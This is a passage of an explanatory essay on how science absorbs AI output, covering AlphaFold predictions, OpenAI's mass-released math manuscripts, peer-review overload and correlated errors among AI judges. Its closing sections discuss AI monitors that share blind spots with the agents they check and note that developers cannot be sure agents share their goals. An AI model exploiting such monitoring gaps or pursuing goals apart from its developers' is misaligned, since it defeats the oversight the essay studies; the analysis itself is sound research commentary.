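Like curl's maintainers, structural biologists received far more results from outside than they could check one by one. Google DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted protein structures online in July 2021, and a year later there were more than 200 million. But nobody had to judge them all, and the field had spent decades building ways to test such predictions.

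### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. But finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

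The protein folding problem is to work out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. There are too many possible shapes to try them all. By one estimate, a chain of 100 amino acids could take about 10^47 shapes, and testing them all at ten trillion a second would take longer than the age of the universe.

DeepMind's AlphaFold2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a change in the other. By comparing related proteins from many species, the program can infer which parts of the chain are probably close together. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the method in the same month that DeepMind released the code and the first predictions.

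Experimenters had solved the structures of roughly 130,000 different proteins in about five decades. AlphaFold's 200 million predictions were a 1,500-fold increase (Kellogg Insight, *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*). Even for human proteins, experiments had covered only 17 percent of the amino acids (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*).

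### An archive and a blind test

Biologists could open AlphaFold2's predictions with software they already had, because DeepMind published them in the file formats of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures that had existed since 1971. The archive stores the coordinates of each structure's atoms in a common format, and by the early 2000s virtually all journals required authors to deposit their structures there. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 of these structures (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

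The field also had a trusted test in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a competition that had compared prediction methods every two years since 1994. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* explains that the organizers give competitors only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not yet published. The assessors don't know who made which prediction.

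CASP's main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions, and assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Through 2016, the winners' averages rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, at the fourteenth competition (CASP14). AlphaFold2 beat 145 other entries, and nearly two thirds of its predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*.

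Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were members of the assessment team, call the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Hill and Stein cite reports of shock and denial among those who heard it. But there was little room to dispute the result, because DeepMind could not have picked easy proteins or looked up the answers.

### How sure is each part of a prediction?

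Each AlphaFold2 structure comes with two confidence measures. One of them, pLDDT, rates each amino acid from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and between 70 and 90 the predicted path of the protein chain is usually reliable. A score below 50 often means this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

The second measure, predicted aligned error, estimates the error in the relative positions of each pair of amino acids. It is the distance, in angstroms, by which one amino acid would be expected to be off if the predicted and real structures were lined up at the other. Suppose a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link. Both parts score above 90 on the first measure, but the predicted aligned error between them is 25 angstroms. A biologist can then use the predicted shape of each part but should ignore their predicted arrangement.

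Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested how far biologists can trust the first measure. They compared predictions with experimental structures and with 102 maps calculated from X-ray data without using the published structures. For scale, two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 angstroms apart.

| pLDDT | Typical (median) error | Share more than 2 angstroms off |
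|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 angstroms | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 angstroms | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 angstroms | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 angstroms | 77% |
| Two experiments on the same protein, for comparison | 0.3 angstroms | 5% |

Errors rise steadily as confidence falls, so the scores are informative. But in a protein of 300 amino acids that all score above 90, about 30 would on average be badly misplaced, and the scores would not show which. Terwilliger and colleagues also examined side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the main chain and are often responsible for the protein's chemistry. At least 7 percent of the side chains predicted with moderate or high confidence clearly contradicted the X-ray data.

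These proteins were also easier than most. In the test, 86 percent of amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36 percent in human proteins overall.

Some questions can't be answered with AlphaFold2 even when its predicted structure is accurate. It usually gives one shape, though many proteins switch between several as they work. It doesn't account for drugs, metal ions or other molecules that bind to the protein and may change its shape. DeepMind also didn't design it to predict the effect of a mutation that changes a single amino acid. Such a mutation may disable a protein while leaving the predicted shape almost the same. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, does predict how proteins combine with DNA, small molecules and ions.

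### From prediction to experiment

Crystallographers quickly found a use for the predictions because one step of their work already required an approximate structure. X-ray measurements lack the phases needed to calculate an electron density map. Kendrew's group had found the phases for myoglobin by attaching heavy atoms to it, but most crystallographers now use molecular replacement, which gets approximate phases from a known structure with a similar shape. Before AlphaFold2, this was difficult for a protein with no close relative in the archive.

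Hill and Stein found that before AlphaFold's release, crystallographers used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap had shrunk to less than ten points. Among structures that reported a starting model, more than half of those without a close relative used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about a tenth of the others.

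*AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where predictions worked after every model from the archive had failed. The two main crystallography software packages soon added tools that convert pLDDT scores so that predictions could be used this way. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a program that also uses the X-ray data to improve the prediction and the prediction to improve the map.

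Crystallographers are likely to catch a wrong prediction because they routinely set aside some of their measurements, build a model from the rest, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside. They did this long before AlphaFold, and the check works the same way wherever the starting model came from.

Predictions also help with cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which combines images of many frozen copies of a molecule into a map. When the map of a large complex is too blurred to show individual atoms, researchers fit predicted structures of the separate proteins into the map. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that about a fifth of all structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cite AlphaFold2, and that the share was almost twice as high for cryo-EM as for X-ray work.

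Other biologists use predictions to decide which experiments to run. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilization, but not how Bouncer recognizes sperm. Using AlphaFold, the group found a candidate in Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, and predicted that it and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer. The group's later experiments supported this prediction.

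### Did experimental work fall, rise or move?

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline in new structures after AlphaFold2's release, which suggests that predictions could not replace experiments. More than 60 percent of the structures near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

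Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate than others in structural biology with similar earlier records. Google DeepMind (2025) presents this as an increase that users see, but the study measured an association, which may arise because ambitious laboratories both adopt new tools early and solve more structures. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* describes the study as independent and acknowledges that Google DeepMind supported it.

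A large gain among AlphaFold2 users could still be hard to see in the total number of structures. If users produce a fifth of all structures and AlphaFold2 raised their output by 47 percent, total output would be only about 7 percent higher than without it.

Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared those that AlphaFold2 predicted well with those it predicted badly. Full coverage by usable predictions was associated with 41 percent more deposits than no coverage, and with 64 percent more follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive. But few proteins have no coverage at all. Between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins, the difference was 14 percent for deposits and 21 percent for follow-up structures. These are differences between proteins, so the field as a whole did not necessarily grow by as much.

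Most of the extra work addressed questions that AlphaFold2 can't answer, such as what other shapes a protein takes or how it binds another molecule. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and their structures tended to be closer to known ones. Completely new folds became less common among well-predicted proteins.

Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from 245,396 archive entries. The share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and the fall stopped after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points higher than the old trend would have predicted. The change was concentrated in papers citing AlphaFold2 and in proteins it predicted confidently. (Neither Sun and colleagues nor Hill and Stein name a funder in their acknowledgments.)

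The two studies may disagree partly because they define new proteins differently. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70 percent of their sequence, while Mohnen and Gans set the threshold at 50 percent. A protein that shares 60 percent of its sequence with a solved one could therefore count as new in the first study but not in the second. Both studies could be right if biologists moved to proteins that were new but not very different in sequence from solved ones.

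Both results are uncertain. The old decline might have slowed anyway, and laboratories were reopening after the pandemic at about the same time. Mohnen and Gans found that part of the shift away from distant proteins had begun before AlphaFold2. The evidence that experimenters moved toward studying binding and changes in shape is stronger than the evidence that they moved toward or away from unexplored proteins.

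Biologists who use structures without solving them seem to have broadened the range of proteins they study. Hill and Stein compared papers on proteins with and without an experimental structure before AlphaFold2, excluding papers that reported structures. Research on the unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The shift is modest in absolute terms because the solved proteins started with at least nine times as many papers each. Only about 2 percent of the papers in 2024 cited AlphaFold, which suggests that many biologists used it without citing it or that something else contributed to the growth.

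*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) examined the ideas in structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. Cryo-EM reshaped experimental practice across the field, whereas AlphaFold's new concepts seem to have stayed within a small computational community. AlphaFold's wider effect was probably to revive questions that researchers had nearly abandoned, about proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve.

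### Drug discovery

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so many people expected AlphaFold2 to speed up drug discovery. Hill and Stein looked for an early sign of this in a public database of tests that measure whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no increase through 2024 in tests on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved, relative to proteins with solved structures. Their estimate is imprecise, and companies keep much of this work private, so they could have missed an increase.

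A drug developer needs more than a protein's structure. Researchers first have to show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. They then have to find a molecule that binds to it, test the molecule for toxicity and run clinical trials. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers have yet to take the first of these steps for the proteins with newly predicted structures, because biologists knew so little about them.

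Even a drug with an excellent target takes years to develop. Researchers published the structure of an HIV enzyme in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug to block it in 1995. The process normally takes 10 to 15 years, but the AIDS epidemic had led regulators to speed up their reviews. If finding a structure takes one year of a 12-year project, an instant prediction saves at most a twelfth of the time.

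The predictions may also be too imprecise for drug chemistry. An error of one angstrom hardly matters when a biologist compares distantly related proteins, but it can mislead a chemist fitting a molecule into a protein's binding pocket. Henderson writes in *AlphaFold in drug discovery* that whether a prediction is reliable enough depends heavily on the target and the question.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely as the baseline to be cited in clinical articles. But they found no such increase for individual researchers who used AlphaFold2. *AI and science are colliding*, from their own institute, Innovation Growth Lab, calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

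### Why the predictions were easy to absorb

An AlphaFold prediction that goes unread takes up nobody's time, whereas someone had to answer each report sent to curl. Biologists look up the few proteins they are working on, which they already know a good deal about. The confidence scores help them decide what to check first. If they trust a bad prediction, they mostly waste their own time, and their next experiment will often reveal the mistake.

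Crystallographers could also use the predictions quickly because they had long used similar structures as starting models, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would suggest. Results from AI research agents may not come in such a uniform format, and there may not be a 26-year-old blind test to check them.

Experimenters also still had plenty to do after AlphaFold2. At NASA, by contrast, outside solvers had taken over the part of the job that many scientists most enjoyed. Structural biologists lost some of the prestige of being first to determine a protein's structure, but they kept publishing experimental structures in leading journals at about the same rate. Hill and Stein caution that scientists may keep doing experiments partly because they were trained to do them. The field may therefore have taken in the predictions smoothly in part because laboratories changed less than they should have.

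The preparation that made this possible was slow and expensive, and it may not continue. Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories have too little reason to solve the remote proteins that would most help train later AI systems, because other people would get much of the benefit. CASP has also struggled for funding. Greener (2025) writes that it got a reprieve from Google, which owns DeepMind, CASP's most famous competitor.

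## What has happened where AI research labor has already arrived?

A biologist could look up one AlphaFold prediction and ignore the other 200 million. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model of its own. Mathematicians found these harder to ignore because they covered 372 open problems, including many of the best-known ones in some fields.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

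*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions cover about 6 percent of the problems it tried. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

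An average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000, not counting failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a success, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for every problem on which it got a result. Even $11,000 would pay a mathematician for only a month or two.

About 156 of the 372 results (42 percent) came with a complete proof in Lean, so people need to check only that each formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the statements match. The check is quick for some results. For example, one 199-page paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function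 in Lean's standard library.

The other 216 or so results needed expert readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came within 24 hours. The Rundown AI attributes them to a sign error that undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts the same day and others later in October. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in advanced mathematics. The early count is a poor guide to the error rate, since hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers by then.

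Errors can spread because some of the manuscripts rely on others. One 62-page proof deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, and no one had independently confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the whole argument has about an 86 percent chance of being right.

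In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use "verification debt" to mean the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a result. They say an unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, and that the debt begins when somebody builds on it. They recommend deciding in advance which claims people must check before a project continues, because checking everything would halt research.

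### Checking a proof and understanding it

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proof is a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, discussing it, simplifying it and using it in other work. The three doubted that a very long formal proof written for a machine could earn the same confidence, because nobody would put it through this process.

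The proof of the Riemann hypothesis tests both parts of this argument. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line would have taken almost 24 working years, so the community's confidence can't have come from reading it.

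De Millo and colleagues therefore seem to have been wrong about confidence, at least where many people trust the checking program and the statement is easy to inspect. Their case about understanding is stronger. A 76,000-line version of the proof existed by November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer. At the same pace, a person could read it in a little over five weeks. This version did not make the theorem more certain, but it gave people a much better chance of learning why it is true.

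Mathematicians also had little time to absorb one result before the next arrived. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the region where they might lie. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin sliver. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cited the paper and that a follow-up had already appeared. Six weeks later, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made the theorem obsolete, though its method may still be useful. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that mathematicians were still digesting OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow when the October papers came out.

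The Proofs and Prompts blog post *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the first days. Tim Santens had thought the zeta result was "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu went through the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in the field in it. Nicholas Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding" and expected the papers to take a while to digest.

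Henry Wilton cared about at least 13 of the problems and expected checking and digesting those proofs to take months. The write-ups varied greatly in quality. Wilton also objected that OpenAI released them without naming authors, submitting anything to journals, or explaining how it chose the problems. Wilton sees open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over generations to give their field goals and a measure of progress, and thinks OpenAI used up a large part of it at once.

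This complaint is different from doubting the proofs, and checking them in Lean can't resolve it. Henry Bradford similarly worried that young people may no longer have a reason to spend the years it takes to become good enough to contribute to mathematics. If he is right, the field could lose the people it needs to understand later results.

Roman Sauer had a happier experience. Sauer recognized an unusual technique in the model's solutions to two very different problems. It came from another branch of mathematics, and Sauer had once used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and urged mathematicians to take a much broader view of what they do. Few others could have recognized the technique so quickly, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that people need related knowledge to take in new results. All these responses are first impressions from people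 who chose to send them in, so they don't show what most mathematicians think.

### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors show that they understand their work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its program committee says AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each author can submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it.

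The two previous conferences had each received about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. Unless the committee recruited more reviewers, each reviewer had about twice as many papers to judge. The rules may still have kept submissions down, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

Requiring a video is sensible because the author does the extra work, much as Stenberg wants people who report flaws in curl to describe them in their own words. The video tests whether somebody understands the proof, which Lean doesn't test. But it can't show that the result is worth knowing, and a good speaker could give a clear talk about a proof with a hidden mistake.

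### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies see both the research and its effects, so their data could show whether the extra labor speeds up progress. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often agents finished a delegated task without help. The last two columns here show how much time delegating would save if checking a task takes a sixth as long as doing it and a person has to redo every failed task from the beginning.

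| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October | Time saved in March | Time saved in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 6% | 29% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | −4% | 18% |

On these assumptions, delegating the longer tasks in March would have taken more time than it saved. By October it was clearly worthwhile. Doubling the success rate on the shorter tasks more than quadrupled the time saved, because people have to check the result whether or not the AI succeeds. Real savings may be larger, since a researcher can often fix a failing task with a short correction.

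Better delegation may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, and researchers probably learned what agents are good at. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates varied widely, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

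OpenAI also asked 101 people what three months of access to its best agents was worth to them. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find the agents very useful. In interviews, however, they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

There is less evidence about what researchers do with the time they save. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, in which 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

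At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The company weighted each task by the hours a person would need to do it, and based the figure partly on Claude's own ratings.

Neither company's task data measure progress itself, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure Anthropic's. In an assessment published on November 5, it estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

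A commenter on the forum LessWrong thinks OpenAI's data cast doubt on that explanation. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the company's November charts as showing that researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold after July and code changed per contributor rose about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. The commenter would expect an obvious effect at OpenAI too if AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's progress.

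This doubt is reasonable, but counting experiments also has problems. Researchers may run fewer and better experiments if an agent catches mistakes beforehand, or larger ones that use more computing power. OpenAI had noted in September that computing power also limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. Agents can write code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but if the company only has hardware for ten, the other ninety have to wait.

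### When a good paper is cheap to imitate

Journals were short of reviewers before AI agents arrived. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled while the share accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. Editors therefore needed about twice as many invitations to get the same number of reviewers, since 100 invitations produced 43 reviewers in 2018 and 200 produced 44 in 2024.

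AI is adding to the load. Achim also cites an estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce 24 to 89 percent more manuscripts, depending on the field and the researcher. Main-track submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026). AI can't account for all of that growth, because machine learning was already expanding quickly.

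In Achim's model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor can see only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it looks. Scope takes more effort for weaker researchers to produce, so it helps the editor tell them from stronger ones. The editor decides how deeply to review each paper, and reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to establish something valuable.

Peer review breaks down in stages as papers take less work to produce. Weaker researchers can more easily write papers that look like the best ones. The editor can respond by requiring papers to cover even more, but reviewers then have more to check in each one. Eventually reviewers can't reasonably spend enough time to tell good papers from bad, and the editor has to treat them more alike. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers and get less out of reviewing, so they volunteer less time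 for it.

A simpler example shows why the loss can be so large. Suppose reviewers offer 100 hours, each review takes 10, and a strong paper adds 10 units of reliable knowledge while a weak one adds 1. An editor who can pick out the strong papers gets 100 units from ten reviews. If the editor can't tell them apart and half the papers reviewed are weak, ten reviews yield 55 units. If reviewers then cut their time in proportion to that drop, to 55 hours, the total falls to about 30 units.

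Achim proves that, beyond some point, making research cheaper to produce stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. The model doesn't show where that point is or whether any journal has reached it. Society could still benefit overall, because research costs less to produce.

The result depends on the editor being unable to see quality. In the model, when editors can see quality, making research easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge and may increase it. Lean partly meets this condition in mathematics because it shows whether a proof is correct with almost no work from a reviewer. It doesn't show whether a theorem is important, so editors could still fill their journals with correct but unimportant theorems. In most other fields, editors can't see either correctness or importance.

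In the model, better tools for checking and more informative screening before review would help. Achim also considers submission fees that rise with a paper's scope. In a version with two types of researcher, these fees can fully solve the problem once papers are easy enough to produce. But they could also keep out good researchers who have little money, which matters more in practice than in that version of the model.

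A researcher who wants to use a theorem may check its main step, and another may run a paper's code, but their findings usually stay in private notes. Zong and Zhang propose a shared record of these checks, stating the exact claim and version checked and how thorough the check was. Checking one step would count for less than repeating the whole analysis. The system would then direct people to uncertain, important claims that few others had examined. It is still a proposal, and a flood of poor papers could overwhelm it too.

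AI can also do some of the reviewing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, survey 230 publications and institutional records and find AI reviews already in use on a large scale, including in a pilot at a major AI conference. They warn that tests of AI reviewers can overstate their reliability in use. An author can repeatedly submit a draft to the same kind of reviewer and change the presentation until the score improves, without improving the science.

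*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct experiment on this kind of checking. It randomly assigned researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results. Teams without AI succeeded 94 percent of the time, teams with AI help 91 percent, and teams that let the AI lead with as little guidance as possible about 37 percent. The teams used 2024 versions of ChatGPT, so the 37 percent figure is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The human-only teams also found more major errors than the AI-assisted ones. That finding may still hold for newer AI if it reflects how people check work when they can rely on an AI, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

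### What stays scarce?

If AI gets much better at checking research as well as producing it, checking may no longer be the bottleneck. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos considers an extreme case in which AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer. DeBardeleben argues that four things would then limit science: choosing worthwhile questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having an accountable institution decide what to do about it.

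Mathematics has the fewest of these limits, because a computer can both generate a candidate answer and check it. DeBardeleben's example is the puzzle of how many points a network can have if each point has a limited number of connections and any two points are within a limited number of steps of each other. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions. In 2026, through October 7, people replaced records 192 times, in 80 of those versions. No laboratory could run physical experiments at that pace, but the table's history is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

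DeBardeleben raises the objection that choosing questions and checking claims are also forms of reasoning, so if AI makes reasoning easy, it should make them easy too. The reply is that some steps need more than reasoning. An AI system can't deduce the result of a measurement that nobody has made, and it can't give itself the public authority to accept a risk.

This reply works well for experiments and authority. A telescope has only so many hours of observing time however clever its users are, and somebody has to answer for the decision if a system turns out to be unsafe. The reply is less convincing for choosing questions. Current AI seems weak at this, but the evidence comes from particular systems, and better ones may not share their weaknesses. DeBardeleben cites a test in which the best automated method for ranking hypotheses was far from reliable. In another study, a system that ran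 for up to 2,000 rounds stopped reaching more distant concepts after a few hundred, though it kept finding new connections between the ones it had already reached.

There is some evidence that people's advantage in ideas is already changing. When OpenAI's interviewees discussed the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

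## Which comparisons with AI research labor fail, and which lessons survive?

AI agents may soon supply ideas as well as labor, but even as labor they differ from the clerks, physicists and volunteers of earlier surges. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Agents can take over some of the training and checking, and their abilities change every few months. Developers can't be sure that their agents share the goal, and much alignment research has no clear test of whether it worked, such as a rocket launch. The earlier cases are also a biased sample, because people mostly remember successes.

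### Copies share mistakes

Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only 0.032 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, all five miss it 20 percent of the time, so the last four reviews add nothing.

Real AI reviewers fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

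**effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)**

Here *n* is the number of judges, and the correlation runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, but this comparison favors human judges because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people.

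A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling products for online shops, estimates that 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 votes, yet together they beat each individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best judge did about as well as the panel or better.

Using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

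Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers both accept a false claim, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates:

**both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + correlation × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

In one of their tests, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If two reviewers from the same family each accept 20 percent of false claims, replacing one with a model from another family would reduce the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the same family but halving both error rates would reduce it to 4.2 percent. In the actual tests, on 15 models, mixing families changed the share by less than one percentage point, and with one method the share rose slightly.

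Better models should therefore let fewer mistakes through, but a second reviewer may catch a smaller share of the first one's mistakes. If each reviewer's error rate falls from 20 to 5 percent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 8.8 to 3.1 percent. But the second reviewer then repeats 62 percent of the first one's mistakes, up from 44 percent.

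The problem may be worse for questions of judgment. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong.

People also make the same mistakes as each other, even when they work separately. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students to write the same program separately and ran a million tests on the results. Most of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but in some tests eight of them failed together. People and AI differ in degree in how much they share mistakes, and this difference matters more when an institution can cheaply add another thousand copies of an AI.

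These findings weaken both the case for parallel teams as insurance and the lesson of Galaxy Zoo, whose astronomers could rely on large numbers of votes. Gertrude Blanch's rule that a result should be checked by a method unlike the one that produced it holds up better. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a software reviewer who sees only the code can check it only against itself, and so also needs a separate statement of what the code should do.

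A different model may still be worth trying. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent, missing 65 errors. Two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model may simply have been a better reviewer.

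### AI can do some of the absorbing

The Penrose effect depends on newcomers learning from experienced people. An agent can instead read what earlier agents wrote, and instructions that help one agent can immediately help a thousand others. AI can also summarize results, assign tasks and review work. If AI did all this well, extra labor would come with its own trainers, gatekeepers and reviewers, and many of the limits in the earlier cases would disappear.

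In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built a small version of such an organization using Anthropic's models. Four "librarian" agents surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel and posted their results and code to a shared forum. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper about its method. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected work that broke the rules.

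Some of these arrangements seem to have helped. On one problem, the agents achieved about 23 percent of the possible improvement with the forum and 17 percent without it. In another comparison, the figure was 29 percent with the literature survey and 21 percent without it. Each condition had only one run, so the differences could be due to chance.

But the monitor and the researchers used the same model, so they may have had the same blind spots. The agents also produced 1,601 short papers. At 15 minutes each, a person would need ten working weeks to read them all.

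An AI reviewer could choose which papers deserve a person's time, but that makes its judgment more important. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) concludes that current models can usefully comment on papers under human oversight but should not score or screen them. The audit tested only two models on papers from one venue, so its conclusion may not hold for newer models.

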